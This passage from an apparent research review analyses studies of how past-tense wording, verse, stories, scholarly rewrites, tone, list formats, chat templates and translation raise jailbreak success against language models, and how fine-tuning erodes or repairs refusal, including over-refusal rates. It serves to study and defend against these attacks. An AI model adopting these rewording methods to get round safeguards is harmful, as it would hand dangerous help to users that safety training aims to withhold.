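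A better control would add a present-tense question about what other people do. The closest available evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose indirect and hypothetical questions didn't make unsafe answers more common on average. This suggests the question form alone isn't enough to increase unsafe answers, although they used different models and some of their questions had lost the original intent.

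### Repairing the gap

Fine-tuning closed the gap easily, though with a drawback. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed the refusals with varying numbers of ordinary conversations. The success rate with 20 past-tense attempts per request, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the data, and to zero when they made up 5%.

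Over-refusal rose at the same time. The untuned model refused 3% of 100 borderline but harmless requests about similar topics. That rate rose to 6% with 2% refusal data, 22% with 5%, and 61% with 30%. The model with 2% refusal data still compares well with Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and had a past-tense success rate of 27%.

Since the test requests were new, the model had not simply memorised what to refuse. But it may have learned either that a harmful request remains harmful in the past tense or that it should refuse questions about how people once did something risky. Both lessons fit the training data. All 394 past-tense examples ended in a refusal, and the ordinary conversations probably contained few questions of that form, so the form itself was a good predictor of refusal. Xue and colleagues found the same problem with the innocent parts of harmful training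 requests. Harmless questions about the past, such as how the police used to catch forgers, would help distinguish the two lessons.

### Later tests of tense

Said and Sani tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus at the end of 2025 with 60 prompts about harms relevant to Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, homemade guns and election interference. Each prompt appeared in English and in Hausa, a West African language, and in four time frames: past, present, future, and a convoluted mix of past and future. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions. Every model received each version once, for 1,440 answers in all, so no language or time frame got more attempts than another.

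The table shows the share of safe answers, averaged over the three models from the published rates.

| | Past (%) | Present (%) | Future (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.3 | 42.8 | 53.9 |
| Hausa | 17.8 | 37.2 | 60.6 |

The order is the same in both languages, and in each of the three models when the languages are combined. The largest fall was GPT-5.1's in English, from 61.7% safe in the present tense to 16.7% in the past. In Hausa it started at only 30.0% and fell to 15.0%, nearly the same level as in English. Models more than a year newer than GPT-4o are evidently still vulnerable to the past tense.

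These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, though. The models gave unsafe answers to 60% of the present-tense prompts, compared with almost none of the direct requests in the 2024 study. This is probably partly because some prompts were mild, such as those about cheating in exams or tampering with a utility meter. A teacher might well ask how students cheated five years ago, and it is hard to say that refusing a prompt like that is the safe response.

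The effect of the future tense also reversed, from more unsafe answers than a direct request in 2024 to fewer in this study. One reason may be that the 2024 models refused nearly all direct requests, so the rate of unsafe answers had little room to fall. Another is that this study asked about events ten years ahead, which calls for predictions, and these are less useful as instructions. If so, the future-tense versions were safer partly because their content was less harmful.

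The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched human labels on 86.7% of 270 sampled answers, and it missed harm more often than it marked safe answers as harmful. It may also have been too lenient towards other Gemini models. On a smaller sample, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. Neither problem is large enough to produce a fall of 45 points, unless the judge's errors were heavily concentrated in one tense.

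### Verse

Verse is further from ordinary prose than a change of tense, and its effects vary much more between models. The requests in these studies are written as poems. Instructions to write a poem are a separate case, relevant as a style of training data. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models from nine developers. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction. They also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse, taken from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They gave each model each prompt once.

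The hand-written poems drew unsafe answers 62% of the time. For the converted prompts, the average rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. The rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Hand-written poems (%) | AILuminate in prose (%) | AILuminate in verse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95 | 8.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 10.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 90 | 2.9 | 55.4 |
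| Grok 4 | 35 | 16.0 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to prompts in verse than to prompts in prose, and GPT-5 nano's rate rose only from 0.8% to 1.5%, although the paper's title calls the method universal. A model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size did. Whatever the reason, models from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly kept refusing when requests were in verse, which defeated most of the other models, so failure is not inevitable.

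Within the GPT-5 and Claude families, the smallest models were best at resisting harmful requests written in verse. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand what a metaphorical poem is asking for, or may refuse when a prompt is confusing. Sending the same models harmless requests in verse would show whether they understand poems and whether they refuse them regardless of content.

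The converted prompts are better evidence than the hand-written poems because each has a prose original to compare it with. The hand-written set has only 20 items, and the results table labels them the "top 20", so they may have come from a larger pool. The 62% rate for this set is also hard to interpret without the rate for the same requests in prose.

Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, criticises the study for treating verse as a single thing, without separating metre, rhyme, figures of speech and complexity. Queiroz also objects that language models both wrote most of the poems and judged most of the answers. DeepSeek-R1 served as converter, judge and tested model. People labelled a sample of 600 answers and broadly agreed with the judges. Queiroz proposes testing prose with the irregular syntax and broken logic of experimental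 fiction. If such prose worked as well as the poems, the important factor would be distance from ordinary instructions, and verse would be just one way to achieve it.

### Rhyme and hazard words

Several of the same researchers then analyzed the poems more closely in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026). They tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, on almost the same 1,200 prompts in prose and on DeepSeek-R1's poetic versions of them. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems.

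To find out which features of a poem were responsible, the researchers edited 30 prose–poem pairs one device at a time. They removed a device such as alliteration, rhyme or inverted syntax from poems that had drawn unsafe answers, and added it to prose that had drawn safe ones. If a device caused the failures, removing it should restore refusal and adding it should lead to unsafe answers.

No single device reliably changed the safety label. On average, a change to one device altered the label in about 16% of cases, in either direction. Removing rhyme from 30 unsafe poems made 5 of the answers safe, and adding rhyme to 30 safe prose prompts made 7 of the answers unsafe. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, and they are not far above the 5% to 12% of labels that changed in Larsen's study when the same prompt was sent again.

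The seven prose prompts are the most informative result in the study. The researchers examined them and found that rhyme had not caused the change. To make the lines rhyme, they had needed to replace words that usually provoke a refusal with rhyming synonyms, and these substitutions seem to have caused it.

The same confound affects the main comparison between prose and verse. The benchmark prompts generally name the harmful thing, while the poems tend to replace its name with a metaphor. The comparison therefore covers mostly two of the four possible combinations of form (prose or verse) and wording (literal or metaphorical).

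| | Hazard words present | Hazard words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Prose** | Benchmark prompts | Largely missing |
| **Verse** | Largely missing | Converted poems |

Sorokoletova and colleagues filled some of the gaps. When they moved the harmful terms from the prose versions into the poems, the safety of the answers changed. Exchanging fairly neutral words did not have this effect. They conclude that the failures come from many small irregularities accumulating, combined with the loss of words that the model learned to refuse. The evidence for the second part is stronger, which is what one would expect from the invented hazard-word model.

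When a model responds to a metaphor with practical help for the original harmful aim, it has worked out what the metaphor stood for. For these failures, which matter most, that weakens the objection that replacing the hazard words may change the content and make the request less harmful. A more serious limitation is that the swap used only 30 pairs and one model of modest size. GPT-5 and the Claude models, which mostly resisted verse, may rely on hazard words much less.

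The converted poems were also, on average, 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to disguise the original request and to make the poem call for practical guidance, which goes well beyond changing the style. It also had to make the poem ask for an answer that did not rhyme. This helps with labeling, because judges label prose answers more reliably than literary ones, but the prose prompts contained nothing comparable. A conversion that changed only the style might have produced a much smaller effect.

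Before the main experiment, the researchers used 20 matched pairs of poems and prose prompts for calibration and labelled the answers by hand. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect of verse. Still, a rate of 62% on a set of poems is weak evidence that verse matters if the model would often have answered the same requests in prose.

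The researchers also examined the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token gets when the model writes the next one. They summarised the attention during the first 50 tokens of each answer in 72 numbers, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on those numbers. One probe classified prompts as prose or verse with 98.5% accuracy. Others predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with only 67% accuracy for prose and 66% for verse, compared with a little over 50% at best from guessing.

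Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognises verse but fails to connect this to a judgement of harm. The first inference is reasonable but unsurprising, since poems are punctuated and laid out differently from prose, and attention to punctuation was among the best clues to the format. The second is less well supported. The 72 numbers are averages that discard most of the detail, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may compute safety in parts they did not examine. A weak probe shows only that these numbers carry little information about safety. The model may still represent harm clearly in verse, and finding out requires looking elsewhere in its activations.

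### Tales and scholarly disguises

In a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) replaced the poems with stories. They wrote 40 short cyberpunk tales, each containing a harmful procedure, and asked models to analyse the plot's structure. The attack success rate across 26 models was 71.3%, with averages of 47.5% for Anthropic's models and about 91% for Qwen's and Meta's.

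The premise that the content stays unchanged is hardest to defend here. The prompt asks for literary analysis, a task models have good reason to perform, and the analysis requires them to restate what the characters did. The attack therefore relies on competing objectives as much as on style. The tale itself may also supply some of the harmful detail, so a model that summarises it faithfully may add less than the success rate implies. The paper predicts that tales with an analysis task will succeed more often than the same requests put directly or as ordinary fiction, but its results compare the tales only with the earlier poems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the GPT-5 models had resisted the poems but complied with the tales much more often. The added task is a plausible reason, although the requests also differed.

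The most recent test, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), extends this approach to other literary and scholarly forms. A model rewrote AILuminate prompts in five ways, including as dense bureaucratic language, archaic theological argument and stream-of-consciousness memoir. The 31 models tested, all from spring 2026 or earlier, gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time to the original prompts and 55.1% of the time to the rewritten ones. The rate for rewritten prompts ranged from 36.8% for the memoirs to 64.7% for the theology.

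| Model | Unsafe answers to rewritten prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 |

Galisai and colleagues conclude that safety training generalizes weakly and that a deep understanding of avoiding harm remains an unsolved problem. Their figures show that a low rate on plain prompts is a poor guide to what a determined user could obtain. They are much weaker evidence about style, because every rewriting also adds a task, such as resolving a theological debate or interpreting a memoir. The paper describes the benchmark as exploiting both competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The obvious control would be to give the same tasks with plainly worded text.

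The judging probably widened the gap as well. The judges saw the model's answer without the request and had instructions to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain. They would be much less certain about a long interpretation of an invented theological dispute than about a short refusal, so false alarms would be more common for the rewritten prompts. It is unclear how much of the 51-point difference this explains, but the bias would have to be very large to explain most of it.

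### Tone and politeness

Changes of register are a more modest test, because people do write to chatbots politely, anxiously or rudely. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) put 512 harmful requests into eleven tones, including polite and formal, curious, fearful, flattering and threatening, using both fixed templates and rewrites by GPT-4.1. They sent the results to 16 models at temperature 0.

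Changing the tone of requests reportedly raised attack success rates by as much as 57 percentage points. The largest increase was for Llama 3.2 3B, where the rate on HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with the GPT-4.1 rewrites. Across all 16 models, the published HarmBench rates average 10.4% for the original wording and 36.1% for the rewrites, yet no single tone averaged above 13.8%. These averages seem compatible only if the 36.1% counts a request as a success when any of the eleven tones worked, which would mean the rewrites had eleven attempts at each request and the original wording had one.

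The rates for single tones show a different pattern. On HarmBench they were 13.8% for curious wording, 13.2% for fearful and 12.2% for compassionate. Polite and formal wording was at 7.8%, below the average for the original requests. Threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive wording all stayed under 3%. If these averages are comparable, formality did not make models less safe overall, and hostility made them noticeably safer. However, the tone affected which requests drew unsafe answers. Nearly half of the unsafe answers to polite wording came from requests that the same models had handled safely in the original form.

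Even the tone of a request conveys more than style. Curiosity suggests a purpose, and fear suggests that the user may need protection. The templates add threats to leave for another model, pleas or praise, and some press the model directly for an answer. A model that is more forthcoming with a frightened user than with a menacing one might be reasoning sensibly from poor evidence.

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the emotional prompts in a neutral tone before the tested models saw them. The rate of unsafe answers fell sharply, which they take as causal evidence that tone was responsible. But neutral rewriting often brought the rate well below that of the original requests. For Llama 3.3 70B, on requests from a collection of real jailbreak prompts, the rate was 59.6% for the original wording, 73.1% with the added tones and 14.6% after neutral rewriting. Removing the added tones can't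 explain the drop from 59.6% to 14.6%, so the rewriting must have taken out something else, perhaps the parts of those prompts designed to get around refusals, or some of the harmful content itself.

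## Formatting and what harmless training data teaches about it

A tuned model that responds to the style of a request may have learned to do so from harmless training data. Most of this data pairs ordinary requests with helpful answers, and many of the requests ask for a format such as a list. If harmful requests elsewhere in the training data rarely ask for lists, asking for a list becomes evidence that a request is harmless. The model can then lower its training loss by complying more readily with requests that ask for one.

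Suppose that a developer's data contains 10,000 harmless requests, 2,000 of which ask for a list, and 500 harmful requests, 5 of which do. The format is 20 times as common among the harmless requests (20%) as among the harmful ones (1%). If format is otherwise unrelated to content, Bayes' rule gives

odds of harm, given content and format = odds of harm, given content × P(format | harmful) / P(format | harmless)

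If the content alone suggests a 90% chance of harm, the odds are 9 to 1. Asking for a list divides them by 20, which brings the probability down to 31%. A model that refuses whenever the probability exceeds 50% would now comply. This inference is sound for requests that resemble the training data, but it fails once people with harmful aims start asking for lists too.

Asking for a list is only partly a matter of surface style, because it describes the answer the user wants. But it usually doesn't change the purpose of the request, and harmful instructions are about as dangerous in a list as in a paragraph.

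### Benchmark requests without their format phrases

Xiao and colleagues found that 32 of 36 models complied more when a benchmark request included a phrase such as "create a list of". The effect was largest in Mistral's models and small or reversed in the Llama and Gemma families. It was not significantly related to a model's size or release date.

They looked for an explanation in the models' attention. For each of the 35 models with open weights, they took the average attention to the words of the format phrase and subtracted the average attention to the words of the core intent. Models with a larger difference tended to show a larger effect (rank correlation 0.456). This relationship is moderate, with one ranking accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.456² ≈ 0.21). Models from the same family also tend to behave alike, so the 35 models amount to fewer than 35 independent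 observations. The paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all.

A more direct clue comes from the OLMo models, whose instruction data is public. The format phrases that led to compliance shared more two-word sequences with that data than the phrases in requests that the models still refused. The Bayesian account predicts this. But phrases common in instruction data may also just be clear ways of asking for something.

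That possibility points to a weakness in the whole comparison. Removing the phrase from "create a list of healthy snacks" leaves "healthy snacks", which is no longer a request. Given a harmful fragment like this, a model might offer a definition or ask what the user wants, and a judge would correctly label the answer safe. The phrase can also name the thing requested, so in one published example, a request for a script that exploits software flaws loses any mention of a script. In another, the edit instead makes the request more direct, turning a question about how to write a deceptive email into a command to write one.

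GPT-4o stripped down the requests and could use only words from the originals. A second model then checked for entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another, and the researchers checked 100 examples by hand. These steps guard against changes of topic, but a fragment can follow from a request and still omit part of it.

Xiao and colleagues also ran a control with 50 harmful intents, adding each of six format instructions to every intent.

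| Added format | Average change in attack success rate (percentage points) | Models with an increase, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| List | +1.5 | not available |
| Code | +3.5 | 20 |
| Legal document | +5.1 | 16 |
| Poem | +10.2 | 19 |
| News story | +13.4 | 23 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 | 31 |

The control only partly answers the objection, because the baseline is still a bare intent and every instruction turns it into a fuller request. But if a fuller request were enough to make models comply, all six formats should have had a sizeable effect. The list instruction added only 1.5 points, less than one extra success per model in 50 attempts. This small increase also weakens the case that asking for a list makes models as released much more likely to comply.

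The larger effects are harder to interpret. A news story about a crime is a different kind of document from instructions for committing it. Shakespearean English is a better test because it changes the language of the answer but not the kind of document. But asking for it also adds an unusual instruction, so competing objectives could explain some of the compliance.

### Fine-tuning on one format

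The second part of the study is much better evidence because it changes the training data. Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and stripped them to their core intent. They then made versions that asked for a list or a poem, with the format phrase at the start or the end. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each version. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each version and on the original wording, then tested each model on the 2,134 harmful requests in six styles: original, stripped, and the four list and poem versions.

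Every kind of training raised the attack success rate in every test style. List data raised it the most overall, including on requests that didn't ask for lists, and the original, varied wording raised it the least. The rate rose much further where the training and test formats matched. Mixing in more of the stripped instructions reduced this extra rise, while the position of the phrase made little difference.

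The objection about bare fragments doesn't apply to the extra rise. Let A(s, t) be the attack success rate of a model trained on format s and tested on format t. The effect of matching is

[A(list, list) − A(poem, list)] − [A(list, poem) − A(poem, poem)]

Each bracket compares two models on identical test prompts, so the phrase's effect on a prompt's content can't explain the difference between them. The reported pattern corresponds to a positive value. It shows that harmless data can make a model more compliant in a particular format, but not that this happened to the 36 released models, most of whose training data is private.

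The attack success rate still rose significantly when the harmful requests asked for a list in words that differed from the training phrase. It rose considerably less when the requests shared only an opening word with the training data and did not ask for a list. Tuning had therefore taught the model something about being asked for a list, which is broader than a word trigger but still isn't about harm. Some of the rise may also have come from the models getting better at writing in the format they had trained on, which might have turned clumsy attempts at harmful help into usable ones.

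### Repair with safety examples in the same format

Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless instructions in one format, plus safety examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. Some models received the safety examples in their original, varied wording. Others received 50 examples rewritten to match the format of the harmless data, a method called SafeStyle. The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on requests in the training format.

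| Training format | No safety examples | Original wording | Matched format |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

With matched safety examples, the rate ended below its starting point in all six formats, and it did so for a Qwen and a Gemma model too. The contrast was greatest for Qwen2.5 3B trained on legal documents, where the rate rose by 70.5 points with no safety examples and by 44.5 with ordinary ones, but fell by 6.4 with matched ones.

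The confound explains why so few examples can be enough. If the harmless instructions always ask for a poem and the safety examples never do, the model can fit all the data by format alone, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Once the 50 safety examples also ask for poems, format no longer predicts whether to refuse, and the model has to use something else. Models don't always rely on format, however. When the harmless instructions asked for lists, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well as ones that also asked for lists.

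This repair is better designed than the past-tense repair described earlier because it pairs the format with both refusals and helpful answers, whereas every past-tense example ended in a refusal. But Xiao and colleagues measured usefulness by the quality of answers to ordinary instructions and did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown. The extra benefit of matching also seems mostly limited to the matched format. After training on legal documents, the attack success rate averaged over six formats fell by 1.5 points with matched examples and 0.9 with ordinary ones.

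### Lists and mathematics

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary and harmless instruction datasets, weakened refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked which harmless examples were responsible. They found many lists and mathematics problems among the examples that weakened refusal most, and tested both kinds directly by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 100 examples at a time.

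| Harmless training examples | Attack success rate on AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Random | 13.0 |
| Lists | 39.4 |
| Mathematics | 56.3 |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5 |

The last row is the most informative, because the questions stayed the same and only the form of the answers changed. The test requests were ordinary AdvBench commands, so the damage spread well beyond requests for lists. He et al. suggest that learning to open with a list item displaces the apology that usually begins a refusal. If so, the important factor is the form of the model's own answers.

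The result for mathematics doesn't separate style from content, because mathematics problems differ from most other instructions in both format and subject. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar result in newer models: fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, causes substantial safety losses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the apparent effect of format could also be an effect of length, because *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) found that its initial method for picking the most damaging harmless examples was biased by their length.

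Later work also casts doubt on the idea that only certain kinds of harmless examples weaken refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of 100 harmless examples chosen at random, for strong conflict with the model's safety training, or for weak conflict. All three weakened refusal to a comparable degree, with attack success rates as high as 85.7%. An earlier study by He and colleagues found a much larger gap, with an attack success rate of only 3.8% for their least damaging Alpaca examples. The two studies started from differently tuned models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues did not select examples by format, so lists could still weaken refusal further, but their result suggests that an unusual format isn't necessary to weaken it.

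Other accounts attribute the cause to how the new data relates to the old. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that harmless data does more damage when it resembles the original alignment data in the model's internal representations. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that newly learned compliance can stay tied to a surface cue in the data, but can spread to harmful requests if there is no such cue.

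Single training runs are weak evidence for any of these accounts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that even the random seed affected the safety measurements. He et al. ran each condition five times. For 100 random GSM8K problems, the attack success rate averaged 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

### Chat templates

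A chat template, which users rarely see, is the fixed text and special markers that software wraps around each message before the model receives it. It can include a safety prompt, an instruction to answer helpfully but safely. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K with and without such a prompt, then tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

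| | Tested without safety prompt (%) | Tested with safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned without safety prompt | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuned with safety prompt | 6.8 | 18.1 |

Safety fell most when the training and test templates matched, the same pattern that Xiao and colleagues later found for lists and poems. Training with the safety prompt even made the model less safe when that prompt was present at test time. Since every training example paired the prompt with a helpful answer, the model may have learned to ignore it. But a safety prompt also has content, so this isn't purely an effect of format.

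Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it at deployment. This method gave weaker protection in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, where attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B still rose by 11.2 points after training on poems and 31.0 points after training on legal documents.

Lyu and colleagues also tried adding 2,483 safety examples to the mathematics data. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell to nearly zero in most conditions. But on 100 harmful requests written to resemble word problems, models trained and tested with the same template still complied with 12 to 14, compared with 0 to 4 before fine-tuning. These requests differed from the safety examples in both style and content, so the result doesn't establish which difference mattered. It is consistent with the later finding that safety examples protect best against requests in the same format.

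A newer study suggests that matching is only part of the template effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". They trained students on the same harmless data with and without the chat template, then tested them on SORRY-Bench with and without it.

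| Student model | Trained with template, tested with it (%) | Trained without, tested with (%) | Trained with, tested without (%) | Trained without, tested without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.4 | 19.2 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.0 | 34.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |

For Gemma, training with the template raised the attack success rate by about 30 points in either test format, so matching the training and test formats contributed almost nothing. For Qwen, each training format did more damage when the test used the same format, as the matching account predicts.

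Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main driver, but their figures show a large loss only when both the student and the teacher used the template. Gemma's rate was 16.0% before distillation, 18.3% when only the student used the template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Mismatched templates may simply have made the student learn less from the teacher.

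### Refusal training and tool calls

Models increasingly use tools by writing structured commands that other software carries out, a format that most refusal training doesn't cover. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training a model to refuse in prose also stops it from calling tools. They gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address, and a tool that could fetch the page. Before any extra training, the models called the tool on 8% to 90% of these requests. When asked only to summarise the same page, they called it 95% to 100% of the time.

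The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 other harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the training data involved tools. In three models, the rate of tool calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the rate on harmless requests stayed at 95% or higher. Refusal training can therefore carry over to a setting that the training data didn't include, though some harmful calls remained.

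The other four models showed no clear evidence of transfer. One called the tool noticeably less often for harmless requests, two stopped calling it for such requests, and one produced repeated tool-call markers. Each model had only one training run, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from differences between the models.

This counts as a style shift if a tool call is a format rather than a new task. The user's purpose is the same whether the model answers in prose or fetches a page first, which favours treating the call as a format. If developers' tool-use data consists mostly of harmless tasks, the model could also take the presence of a tool as a sign that a request is harmless, just as it can with a list. Nawal and colleagues did not test this.

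But a tool call performs an action, so the right decision about making one may differ from the right decision about answering. A model could reasonably read a page before deciding whether to help, or fetch it to classify its content. In 33.6% of the calls on harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. That looks contradictory if the call is just another way of answering, but less so if reading and helping are separate decisions. A model can also comply without calling the tool. Mistral 7B called it on only 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of them, mostly without using the tool.

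These differences make a tool call more like a new task than a new format, so a failure of refusal training to transfer to tool calls is weak evidence that refusal depends on style. A better test of format would have the model write its answer in the same structured form, but with no working tool behind it. If refusal training carried over to that form but not to real calls, the obstacle would be the action rather than the format.

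## Requests in other languages

Translation replaces every word of a request, including any hazard word or format phrase that a model may have learned to react to. A careful translator can still keep the request's meaning, which makes translation a cleaner test of style than rewriting it as a poem or a question about the past. But the model may not know the new language well, so translation can weaken refusal, comprehension or both, and the attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish these effects.

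### The 2023 results

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated AdvBench's 520 requests into 12 languages with Google Translate. They translated GPT-4's answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They reported that GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages.

| Language | Complied (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
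|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

The 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the four low-resource languages, and no single language came near that figure. The same calculation for four high-resource languages gives only 11%, so having four attempts at each request doesn't explain the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages.

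If GPT-4's failures in the four low-resource languages had been independent of each other, the combined rate would have been

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 84%

The actual figure is only a little lower, so a request that succeeded in one language was not much more likely than other requests to succeed in another language. The language and the particular translation probably mattered more than the content of the request.

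In Hmong, GPT-4 refused under 5% of the requests, but two thirds of its answers were unclear. In these, it named the language, translated the request into English, or misread it, for example mistaking a computer script for a theatre script. Yong and colleagues attribute the failures to mismatched generalization. That explanation fits Zulu, where over half of the answers engaged with the harmful request, better than Hmong and Guarani, where unclear answers rather than help replaced most of the missing refusals. Yong and colleagues did not establish whether the machine translation or GPT-4's weakness in these languages caused the confusion.

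Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, reduced the first of those doubts by having native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages to create the MultiJail test set. Unsafe answers were more common in languages with fewer resources, but the rates were much lower than Yong and colleagues had found.

| Model | English (%) | High-resource (%) | Medium-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) |
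|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

The two studies used different prompts and grouped languages by resource level differently. Deng and colleagues count Bengali as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text used in pretraining. Yong and colleagues put it in their middle group. Bengali has about 285 million speakers, and ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28% of the Bengali prompts.

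Deng and colleagues then added a well-known English jailbreak instruction to every prompt. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 28% for English prompts and to an average of 41% for the other nine languages, but the rate no longer depended much on how well resourced the language was. They suggest that the instruction dominated the model's decision, in which case competing objectives outweighed an effect of style.

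### Newer models on the same prompts

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 later models. The table shows the unsafe rate in low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) minus the rate in high-resource ones, which here include English.

| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
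| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that the gap is within one point for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their figures support this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap is 2.8 points. Still, on this test the leading models have largely lost the weakness in low-resource languages seen in 2023. The ten smallest gaps average about −0.2 points. The other three gaps are large, and the models' age or small size can't explain all of them, since Mistral Large 3 is recent and has 675 billion parameters.

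Across all 13 models, the unsafe rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. Lee and colleagues report that this difference is not significant (p = 0.24). That is hard to reconcile with their sample of 81,900 answers, because a standard test would find a 2.3-point difference highly significant if the answers were independent. The average also describes few of the models well, because ten have almost no gap and three have a serious one.

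The gap can also be small when safety is poor in every language. The average of 22% in high-resource languages is far above GPT-4's 3.6% in 2023, although the models and the judging differ.

### Language and setting varied separately

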